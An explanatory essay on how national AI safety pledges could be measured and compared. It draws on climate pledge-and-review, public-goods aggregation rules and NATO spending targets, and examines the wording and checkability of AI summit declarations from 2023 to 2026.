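# Units of commitment and comparability problems for national AI safety pledges

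## What is a unit of commitment, and why do pledges need one?

A national AI safety pledge is a government's public promise to address the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A government might promise to test powerful models before companies release them, pay for research, or make developers report accidents. Such pledges mainly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Much of the work is done by AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that evaluate advanced AI and study its risks, whatever their official names. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists such institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

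No worldwide treaty prescribes what a government must promise on AI safety, or in what terms. Governments have had a similar freedom in climate diplomacy for a decade, under an arrangement called pledge and review, in which each state sets its own commitment and reports on it for others to examine. *‘Incantatory’ governance*, a history of the climate talks, says Japan suggested the idea in July 1991. It was a compromise between the European Union, which wanted binding targets for industrialised countries, and the American administration, which thought such targets too rigid. Negotiators instead adopted binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the Paris Agreement of 2015 returned to Japan's idea. Each party must submit a climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and report on its progress, but it decides what the pledge contains. An introduction to the agreement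 published by the United Nations describes this as a "Goldilocks" solution between Kyoto and the purely voluntary pledges that states made at Copenhagen in 2009.

Nobody fines a party that misses its target. Embarrassment is supposed to move governments instead. They report, others examine the reports, and the laggards face public shame, which *On Effectiveness and Legitimacy of ‘Shaming’ as a Strategy*, citing Jacquet and Jamieson, describes as the agreement's "soft but significant power".

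A unit of commitment is the quantity or act in which a state expresses its pledge and by which others check whether the state has kept it, such as tonnes, dollars, models tested, or hours to report. Pledges need units because others cannot shame a state for lagging unless they can tell that it is. A promise to "take AI safety seriously" has no unit, so no one can show that a government has broken it. A unit solves this problem for a single pledge, but comparing different states' pledges is much harder.

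### Three tests for a set of pledges

Comparability means that an outsider can tell which of two pledges requires more of the state that made it. Aggregation means combining separate pledges into one statement of what they achieve together. Adequacy means that the pledges together are enough for their purpose.

Pledges can be ranked in some cases where they can't be added together. Suppose one government promises to test ten frontier models next year, and a neighbour of the same size promises to run the same tests on six. The first has clearly promised more, but the two together could test anywhere from ten to sixteen different models, because some or all of the six may also be among the ten.

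Money mostly avoids this problem. Pledges of £100 million and £50 million add up to £150 million, provided nobody counts the same grant twice. But adding them doesn't establish whether £150 million buys enough safety research. To judge whether pledges are adequate, governments need a goal and some account of how many units it takes to reach it. The parties to the Paris Agreement aim to hold warming "well below" 2 degrees Celsius, as MIT Climate Portal's *New to Climate Change?* explains, and climate science relates tonnes of emissions to degrees of warming. AI safety has neither an agreed goal nor an agreed way to relate units to one. Developers and governments disagree even about what level of risk is unacceptable, which Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats as a structural weakness of the field.

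### Three invented states

Suppose three states each make one pledge. State A will test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a count that regulators use as a rough first filter for capability. State B will spend £100 million on safety research. State C will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. All three pledges are plausible. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, for instance, proposes a window of about 72 hours for critical incidents, on the grounds that aviation, nuclear power and public health already use similar ones.

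The three pledges can be ranked by converting them into money, but the ranking depends on assumptions about how long the spending lasts and how many models are trained. Suppose developers in A train four models a year above the line, and testing each costs the government £3 million. A's pledge then costs £12 million a year. B gave no period for its £100 million; over five years it comes to £20 million a year. C needs a small office to receive the reports, at perhaps £1 million. On these figures B has promised most, followed by A and then C. But if B meant ten years, its pledge is worth only £10 million a year, less than A's. And if no developer in A trains a model above the line, A's pledge will cost nothing.

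Even with all those figures settled, the ranking would measure only expense. C's rule is cheap, but it might do the most good of the three if a report on the second day let other governments stop an attack before it spread.

The pledges do worse on the second test. Nobody can add models, pounds and hours, so the most anyone can say about them together is that some models will undergo tests, some researchers will receive money, and some incidents will become known sooner. The pledges also fail on adequacy, even individually. A could test every model above its threshold and still not know whether any of them was safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

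### Why tonnes add up

Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so a tonne of carbon dioxide from a Polish power station raises the concentration by the same amount as a tonne from an Indonesian one. The effect on the climate therefore depends on total emissions and hardly at all on their source. The economist Scott Barrett starts from this point in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short piece written for the research organisation Resources for the Future's Weekly Policy Commentary after the 2007 Bali climate conference.

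If three countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 30, 20 and 10 million tonnes, the atmosphere holds 60 million tonnes less than it would have. The total is the same if the first country cuts 10 million tonnes less and the third cuts 10 million more. Diplomats can add tonnes across countries because a tonne of gas has the same physical effect whichever country cuts it. (Many climate pledges are not in tonnes, and the Paris rules have to cover those too.) A regime whose unit lacks this physical basis cannot simply add up pledges in the same way.

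### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists have studied the general question of how separate efforts combine. Their subject is the public good, a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person's use does not diminish. The traditional assumption was that the available amount X is the sum of what each member of the community provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside it. With contributions x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the three are:

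- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of the contributions
- Best shot: X = the largest of the contributions

In Barrett's examples, climate protection depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, while smallpox eradication depended on the weakest link. The last endemic case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate the people around him, the disease would still be here, however well every other country had done. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one successful mission saves everybody and a second adds nothing.

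Suppose three states contribute 10, 6 and 2 units of effort, and a donor has 4 more units to give to one of them.

| Rule | Result with 10, 6 and 2 | If the strongest state gets the extra 4 | If the weakest state gets the extra 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summation | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Best shot | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The unit is the same in every row. Where the extra effort goes doesn't matter under summation, but under the other two rules, extra effort put in the wrong place has no effect.

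The rules also change how states are likely to behave. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with ordinary summation, a public good tends to be underprovided much less under the weakest-link rule and more under best shot. Roughly, a member who slacks under the weakest-link rule lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, while under best shot each member has a reason to wait for someone else to act. In Barrett's asteroid example, a single country would gain far more than the whole mission costs, so his confidence that someone would pay for it doesn't contradict Hirshleifer's result.

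AI safety research may or may not be like that. AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's scheme to AI and classed the technical problem of controlling a very capable system as best-shot. It expected governments that led AI development to make a substantial attempt at the problem if a race between them did not get in the way, which is a big assumption. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) is less confident. It warns that safety may go underfunded by default, and proposes a joint international research project with exceptional computing power and access to models.

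Other kinds of safety work fall under the other rules. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) classes breakthroughs such as formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) as best-shot. It classes basic safety capability and monitoring as weakest-link, because unsafe development in any jurisdiction can endanger all the others, and joint work on assessment standards as aggregate effort, which needs contributions from many states. This last placement is debatable, because Barrett's own table, which AI Impacts reproduces, has two more classes, mutual restraint (countries not doing something) and coordination (countries doing the same thing), and lists technical standards under coordination.

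Under this scheme, B's research funding is mostly a best-shot contribution. A hundred million pounds spread over ten copies of the same mediocre project would achieve less than one good laboratory. A's testing and C's reporting are closer to weakest-link contributions, at least where a developer can move to a state with laxer rules or where a model released in one country is available in all of them.

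A common unit would therefore not be enough. Suppose every state pledged in standard hours of testing per model before release, and three states promised 500, 500 and 20, for a total of 1,020. If the first state doubled its promise the following year, the total would rise to 1,520. But developers in the third state would still release their models after 20 hours, and if one of those models could help criminals break into hospital networks abroad, people in all three states would be about as exposed as before. The headline figure should be the lowest pledge, which is 20 hours in both years.

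Real cases will rarely fit a single rule exactly. The third state's models, for example, might be too weak to matter much. Hirshleifer later allowed for mixtures by writing the rules as a weighted sum, with each contribution's weight set by its rank from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the plain sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have 0, it becomes the weakest-link rule. Weights of 1, ½ and ¼ on contributions of 2, 6 and 10 would give 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5. For AI testing, any choice of weights would currently be a guess.

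*All It Takes Is One* (2021) provides some experimental evidence on whether pledges help under these rules. It compared groups that had to reach a threshold of uncertain height, and thresholds in AI safety are normally uncertain too. Uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for one low contributor, but did not affect contributions under summation. Non-binding pledges improved the odds of reaching the threshold under both rules, most of all under weakest link. This is encouraging for pledge and review, but players in such games contribute in a single currency and can see at once who has promised little. The finding on summation is also in tension with the climate experiments that Mengesha cites, in which cooperation collapsed once players were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay.

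### The proposal for a Paris-style AI agreement

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argued for a Paris-style AI agreement in July 2026 in *What AI Governance Demands*, which Pearls and Irritations republished as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. She admires the Paris model for its voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation. Her AI version would include common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, shared evaluation standards and mandatory incident reporting. Because the United States and China distrust each other, she would depart from the Paris model by adding verification modeled on nuclear agreements and political bodies able to impose consequences on states that ignore their commitments.

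The best argument for the model is that it attracts wide participation. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, updated in 2025, argues that letting parties set their own targets drew over 190 of them into the Paris Agreement, whereas Kyoto's negotiated targets had put off large emitters. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) also concludes that the model can extend to AI, if governments phase it in and make allowances for developing countries.

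The same article in Harvard International Review sets out most of the doubts. Parties to the Paris Agreement must submit a target but need not meet it, so some promise too little and others promise more than they can do. Governments hesitate to criticise one another for fear of drawing attention to their own records. The United States and China may be even less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions. Chatham House adds that agreement by consensus at the United Nations risks being only as strong as the least ambitious states will accept. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety as everybody's responsibility could let the few states with leading developers avoid theirs. Barrett, writing about Kyoto, thought that targets are meaningless without enforcement.

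The lack of a common unit makes weak pledges harder to challenge. When a country sets a weak climate target, critics can usually quantify how weak it is. A government with a weak AI pledge can reply that its contribution is just different in kind, not weaker, and critics will struggle to prove otherwise.

Scholefield and colleagues would replace national pledges with a binding treaty, under which any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would face audits, and an international network of safety institutes could order a pause. Such a treaty would settle the unit at the outset, because every party would work to the same threshold. The Kyoto Protocol also bound industrialised countries to cut emissions, but many of them missed their targets, as Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn From Climate Change* notes, and the United States never ratified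 it.

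## What have governments pledged on AI safety, and in what units?

Governments have not adopted a treaty like the one Scholefield and colleagues want. Since 2023 they have instead issued voluntary declarations, mostly at summits, which are the closest they have come to making AI safety pledges in front of one another. These declarations are hard to compare. The three most recent contain fourteen clauses under which governments would act on AI safety, but none includes a number, and only one has a deadline or names a responsible body.

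### The summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They agreed to identify the frontier AI risks that concerned them all and to build "respective risk-based policies". Each government could choose its own policy, much as under the Paris Agreement, but did not have to submit it or report on it. The signatories also resolved to support an international network of safety research, but did not specify what each would contribute.

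In May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. Outsiders can check whether a country has an institute, but a government could satisfy the clause with a very small one. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement that came nearer to a usable unit, because it had a target date and a subject that they could in principle have expressed in numbers. They said they would work on thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without mitigation, and they hoped to have proposals to discuss before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

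The Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI and invokes the principle that "countries must have ownership of their transition strategies". On safety, its signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The list of signatories released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contains 58 countries, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

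The United States and Britain did not sign. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, the British government cited "national interest", while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation". Leaders at the same summit gave specific figures for investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the European Union presented a €200 billion plan, with €150 billion coming from large companies.

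The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 gave more space to access and economic development than to safety. Its most concrete safety item was the Trusted AI Commons, a platform for sharing technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. Outsiders could count each country's contributions, but no country had to contribute.

### Recognising, intending and committing

The verbs in these texts determine whether a government could ever be in breach. The G7 (2026) declaration, which the digital ministers of seven large industrial democracies issued in Paris on 29 May, mostly uses the weakest ones. The ministers "recognize" that malicious users could use AI to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They "acknowledge" the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme that Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023, and "commend" its revised framework for company reporting. Governments can't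 breach these statements because they only express opinions.

One sentence goes further by stating an intention to act. The ministers "will initiate discussions" under France's presidency to improve the "mutual understanding and comparability" of AI risk assessment frameworks. The discussions are to include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the national safety institutes. The pledge has a deadline of sorts, because the presidency passes to the United States in 2027. But the ministers promise only to start discussions, so a single meeting in December would fulfil the pledge even if the frameworks remained incompatible.

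Twenty-two leaders chose a different verb in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September, around the UN General Assembly. They represent twenty states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The leaders "call for" three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
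- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution, which could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

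A government that calls for something has not promised to do it, even if it belongs to the group it is calling on. The first item, mandatory testing, is especially odd. Companies can't impose it on the whole industry, but most of the signatories lead governments that could propose a law requiring it, and they did not promise to do so. The capability thresholds have no values either. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate them, more than two years after the ministers in Seoul took up much the same task.

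The third kind of verb, "commit", is common only in the Paris Call of November 2026, and even there it can be stronger than the thing promised. Developers who signed are "committed to working on a clear governance structure", a promise they could keep for years without putting one in place. Governments "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers, which is a better promise because they keep it only if the channels exist.

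### The Paris Call

Macron convened the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports that about fifty people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the researcher Yoshua Bengio, and that some participants joined by video. Governments and companies signed the same text, which the French presidency describes as the first declaration of its kind to include commitments from AI companies.

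Two official lists of signatories to the Paris declaration differ, so it is unclear which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists four signatories from civil society and ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six governments and omits one company, Sakana AI.

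Japan, at least, seems to be on the Dutch list by mistake. Global News also counted it among the endorsers, but elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan had decided not to sign because nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage. The nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color, so whoever compiled it may have copied the attendance list. The position of Britain and Sierra Leone is unclear, because they could also have signed after Canada published its version, which noted that the statement was still open to endorsements.

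The American treasury secretary attended, but BetaKit reports that neither the United States nor China signed, and nor did Google or Meta. (Washington and Beijing had agreed in September on a channel of their own for AI incidents.)

The number of signatures is a poor measure of what governments have pledged, because some that did not sign the Paris Call made similar commitments. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that her country would deepen its cooperation on risk assessment and information exchange, which is much of what the signatories promised, and that it intended to host an AI summit as soon as it could. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute and planned to put AI at the forefront of his country's G20 presidency in 2027. His offer included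 a named body and a year, which the Paris Call does not give for any of its state commitments.

The official copies also differ in substance. The Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), describes an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch copy has the same wording, but the Canadian one omits "verification". The word imposes no duty where it appears, but a disagreement over it would be awkward if someone later tried to hold Canada to the text.

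#### Publishing test results in a standard format

In the clause most relevant to comparability, the signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Global News suggests that this would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often issue about their own models.

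The natural unit here is a published finding. Suppose one country's institute evaluates twelve models in a year and publishes findings on three, while another's evaluates two and publishes findings on both. The repository would show three entries against two, so the first country would appear slightly more open, even though it had published only a quarter of its work and the second had published all of it. An outsider could see this only if both governments also disclosed how many evaluations they had carried out, which the Paris Call does not require. A government that carried out no evaluations could comply fully without publishing anything. The Call also does not settle who decides what is sensitive, or whether "our evaluations" includes those that companies run on their own models.

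A few additions would fix most of this. A hypothetical pledge could say that, from July 2027, each signatory's safety institute will publish its non-sensitive findings within 60 days of finishing an evaluation, and will report every January how many evaluations it completed and how many it withheld. It would specify a responsible body, two dates and a number of days, and a journalist could check it in an afternoon.

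#### The other state commitments

Policymakers, researchers and developers are jointly "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Because the promise is joint, no particular party breaks it if the framework is never established. The signatories also commit to ensuring compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but a country with no such standards has nothing to enforce.

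The signatories commit to information sharing and early warning systems for incidents, but they only "recognize" the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents. Similarly, policymakers recognise the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but do not undertake to pass any.

### The state clauses and their units

The table lists what governments have promised to do or urged each other to do. For the three most recent texts, it includes every AI safety clause that calls for governments to act, but not what they only recognised, welcomed or noted. For the earlier texts, it gives the main safety item. The fourth column gives the closest thing to a unit in each case, though it often hardly counts as one.

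| Text | Who would act | What they would do | Nearest unit | By when | How an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Build their own risk-based policies | Policies | No date | Look for a national policy |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Support the creation or expansion of safety institutes | Institutes | No date | See whether one exists |
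| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Proposals | February 2025 | Look for published proposals |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Note earlier voluntary commitments | None | No date | Nothing to check |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsing countries | Share tools and benchmarks on a voluntary platform | Items shared | No date | Inspect the platform |
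| G7 declaration, May 2026 | G7 ministers, under France's presidency | Start discussions on comparing risk frameworks | Meetings | End of 2026 | Ask participants |
| G7 declaration | G7 ministers | Continue expert discussions on detecting AI-generated content | Meetings | No date | Ask participants |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Governments and regional organisations | Develop and coordinate common standards | Standards | No date | Look for published standards |
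| Call for Control | Governments and regional organisations | Strengthen transparency and share incident reports | Reports shared | No date | Only if governments publish a count |
| Call for Control | Governments and regional organisations | Ensure that all regions have access to expertise and evaluation | None | No date | No baseline to check against |
| Call for Control | UN member states | Build on existing international mechanisms | None | No date | Nothing definite to check |
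| Call for Control | UN member states | Explore a new institution | A proposal | No date | Follow UN debates |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Policymakers, researchers and developers | Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk | One framework | No date | Look for the framework |
| Paris Call | All signatories | Reinforce technical cooperation | None | No date | Nothing definite to check |
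| Paris Call | All signatories | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Published findings | No date | Count them, if the number of evaluations is public |
| Paris Call | All signatories | Create a public repository | One repository | No date | Look for it |
| Paris Call | All signatories | Ensure compliance with recognised safety standards | Breaches found and corrected | No date | Read the national authorities' reports |
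| Paris Call | Policymakers, researchers and developers | Share information and set up early warning | Alerts sent | No date | Mostly impossible without confidential records |
| Paris Call | Policymakers | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Channels | No date | Look for them in national law |

Two of the fourteen recent clauses come from the G7, five from the September call and seven from the Paris Call. Splitting the sentences differently might give twelve or sixteen clauses, but none would contain a number. Only the G7 promise to start discussions has both a deadline and a responsible body. The Paris Call mentions the network of institutes only to recognise the role that it "can play".

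The lack of deadlines makes these pledges at least as hard to assess as the lack of numbers does. For example, it is easy to check whether a signatory has whistleblower channels, but one that still had none in 2030 could reply that it was working on them. Without a deadline, no outsider could show when it had broken its promise.

### What companies have promised

Company pledges have tended to be more definite than government pledges. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

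The first of these promises has a unit (a published document) and a date, so anyone could check in February 2025 which companies had kept it. The second is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and largely judges for itself whether a model has exceeded it. Two companies could both keep the promise while accepting very different risks, and the same problem arises when comparing national pledges.

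In late September 2026 President Donald Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outsider can check whether a company has appointed an auditor, though what the auditor finds matters more. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The commitments are the companies' own, so it would be a mistake to count the accord as an American safety pledge, even though the president signed it.

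The Paris Call contains both kinds of promise, and the clauses addressed to developers have more qualifications than those addressed to everyone. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that does not already allow outside evaluation could argue that it need not start. Finally, they commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, so far as the models are "within their control". This excludes copies that other people have downloaded, which matters for signatories such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs that release some of their models openly.

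Joint signature also makes it easy to credit a government with what its companies do. Canada and Cohere both signed the Paris Call. If Cohere publishes a risk assessment of its latest model, the repository could well make Canada look more active, even if the government has done no testing of its own.

### Can voluntary texts be built upon?

Critics of the Paris Call focused on its lack of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA called it toothless. Libnanews notes that the Élysée's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up. He argued that voluntary standards had failed before and that Canada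 needed proper regulation.

The September call had met a similar objection. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the European Union and the United States could act at once by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. If he is right, enforcement under existing law would be a better measure of a government's seriousness than anything in the table.

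Defenders of such declarations reply that governments can build on them. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hoped that the September call would gather momentum until the United States and China joined, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He personally favoured a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left its form open so that some governments' reservations about the United Nations would not block the initiative. On this view, the declarations are deliberately vague because governments would not otherwise sign them. Signatories of the Paris Call similarly credit earlier efforts, including the Seoul company commitments and the September call, with having "laid the groundwork" for cooperation.

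The record gives this reply some support, because the verbs in the pledges did get stronger. In May the G7 ministers committed only to discussing the comparability of risk frameworks. By November France and Canada, both G7 members, had agreed to publish findings in a standard format. All the governments on Canada's list except France had also signed the September call for shared incident reports, and within seven weeks those five states committed themselves to information sharing and early warning.

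The measures the governments attached to those verbs often became weaker, though. The September signatories wanted mandatory testing before deployment, which the Paris Call does not require. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. By November, the corresponding passage recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

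## Should a state pledge resources, procedures or results?

Governments could repair many of the summit clauses by adding numbers and dates, but first they would have to decide what to count. An input commitment is a promise to supply resources, a process commitment a promise to follow a procedure, and an outcome commitment a promise to achieve a result. Here are two invented pledges of each kind, worded as a government might make them:

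- Input: "We will spend at least £50 million of public money on AI safety research every year from 2027 to 2031."
- Input: "Our AI safety institute will employ at least 100 technical staff by the end of 2028."
- Process: "From July 2027, our institute will test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it here."
- Process: "From January 2028, developers must give our regulator evidence that a large model will be safe before they start training it."
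- Outcome: "No AI system developed in our country will cause a disaster that kills more than 100 people before 2037."
- Outcome: "We will keep the yearly chance of such a disaster below 1 in 1,000."

The pledges on evidence before training and on the yearly chance of disaster adapt ideas from *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals addressed to the 2023 British summit. Miotti wants developers to prove their models are safe, instead of leaving auditors to prove they are dangerous.

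| | Ease of measurement | State's control | Link to risk | How to game it | Effect of technical change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Easy, once everyone agrees what counts | High | Weak | Relabel existing spending | Small, though the money may buy less |
| Process | Easy to see that a step happened, harder to judge how well | High over public bodies; needs a law to bind companies | Moderate, if the procedure works | Carry it out superficially | Large, because tests go out of date |
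| Outcome | A disaster is obvious, but its probability is not | Low | Direct | Blame another country, or define "disaster" narrowly | Small |

Outcome pledges address harm most directly, but governments have the least control over whether they meet them. A finance minister can commit £50 million, but nobody can guarantee that no criminal will ever misuse a model. Outcome measures do stay useful as AI changes, since a hundred deaths will mean the same in 2036 as today, whereas a test designed for chatbots may miss what an autonomous agent can do.

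### NATO's spending targets

NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American countries, has relied on an input pledge for two decades. NATO traces the pledge to 2006, when defence ministers agreed on a guideline of spending 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, on defence. McKinsey's *More tooth, less tail* dates the first agreement to 2002 and says 2% was chosen partly for convenience, because NATO's European members were already spending about that much.

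In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO leaders adopted the guideline themselves at a summit in Wales. Countries below 2% would "aim to move towards" it within a decade, and all would aim to spend 20% of their defence budgets on major equipment and related research. In *The Politics of 2 Percent*, Techau (2015) thought it highly unrealistic that all 28 members would ever reach 2%.

Nearly all NATO members eventually met the guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), three members met it in 2014, seven in 2022 and, on early estimates, all 31 with armed forces in 2025. Some then spent less than planned, and revised figures in *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, put Czechia (1.86%), Slovenia (1.57%) and Albania (1.48%) below 2%. Even so, the European allies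 and Canada together raised their spending from 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the pledge. CSIS calculates that these countries' spending rose by 33% in real terms in the eight years to 2022, and by 54% in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Techau had argued that threats affect defence budgets far more than pledges do, and the timing suggests he was right. The pledge may still have helped by giving alarmed governments a common figure to aim at.

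At The Hague in 2025, NATO allies raised their spending target to 5% of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, and up to 1.5% is for related spending such as protecting infrastructure and preparing civilians for emergencies. Each country must submit annual plans, and the allies will review the balance of spending in 2029. ICDS expects five countries to exceed 3.5% in 2026, led by Lithuania at 5.33%.

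Outsiders can add up these pledges, unlike those in the Paris Call, because they are in money. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, estimates that if every ally reached 3.5%, the allies would together spend about $1.4 trillion more in 2035 than in 2024.

#### What counts as defence spending

All the allies use the same definition of what counts toward the 3.5%. It includes soldiers' pensions and research that never produces a weapon, but excludes civil defence. It counts police and coast guards only in proportion to the personnel who have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad.

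These rules matter because NATO applies them itself. In June 2026 the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, said that his country had reported defence spending of 2.01% of GDP for 2025 but NATO had recognised only 1.85%, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO’s 2% defense spending target* (2026). His predecessor, Petr Fiala, insists that Czechia met the target. Governments can still exploit the definition. Techau reports that Britain relabelled parts of its budget as defence to stay above 2%. But Christie (2017), in *In defence of the 2 per cent*, judged that the room for fudging was quite limited, and the Czech dispute supports his view.

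The 1.5% is much looser. SIPRI finds it unclear what spending qualifies, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German think tank quoted by Euronews (2025), warned of "creative accounting". The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* gives the example of a government that could fairly count the cost of strengthening civilian infrastructure to carry heavy armour, but not the entire cost of a new high-speed railway. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicted that 17 allies would meet the 1.5% guideline that year. ICDS noted two days later that the official spending figures do not cover the 1.5%, so outsiders have little to check the prediction against.

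AI safety money would probably be more like the 1.5% than the 3.5%, at least at first, because no body has both an agreed definition of safety research and the authority to reject a government's figures.

### Does spending show capability?

Techau's main criticism of the 2% guideline is that it "measures input instead of output". A country can meet the guideline with troops who are not ready to fight, or whom its government would never deploy. It can also get there by becoming poorer. Suppose a country with a GDP of €500 billion spends €9 billion on defence, or 1.8%. If a recession cuts its GDP to €450 billion, the same €9 billion becomes 2%.

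A bigger budget may also buy little extra if prices rise. SIPRI points out that costs in the defence sector often rise faster than general inflation. A rush of government money into AI safety could mostly bid up the salaries of the few people qualified to do the work.

Spain has acted on this criticism. In June 2025 its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, accepted NATO's targets for weapons and troops but refused the budget attached to them. He offered 2.1% of GDP, "nothing more, nothing less" (Fortune, 2025). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, replied that meeting the targets would take 3.5% (Orain, *Sanchez insists that Spain will not spend more than 2.1% of GDP*, 2025).

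A year later Sánchez claimed vindication. In La Moncloa's *Press conference by the President of the Government of Spain, Pedro Sánchez* (2026), he said a NATO committee had found that Spain met its 2026 capability targets and was the seventh-best performer of the 32 allies while spending 2%. If so, the budget share is a poor guide to capability. But this is Spain's own account, and meeting the 2026 targets doesn't show that 2% will be enough for 2035. Outsiders cannot settle the argument because, as SIPRI notes, the specific targets are secret.

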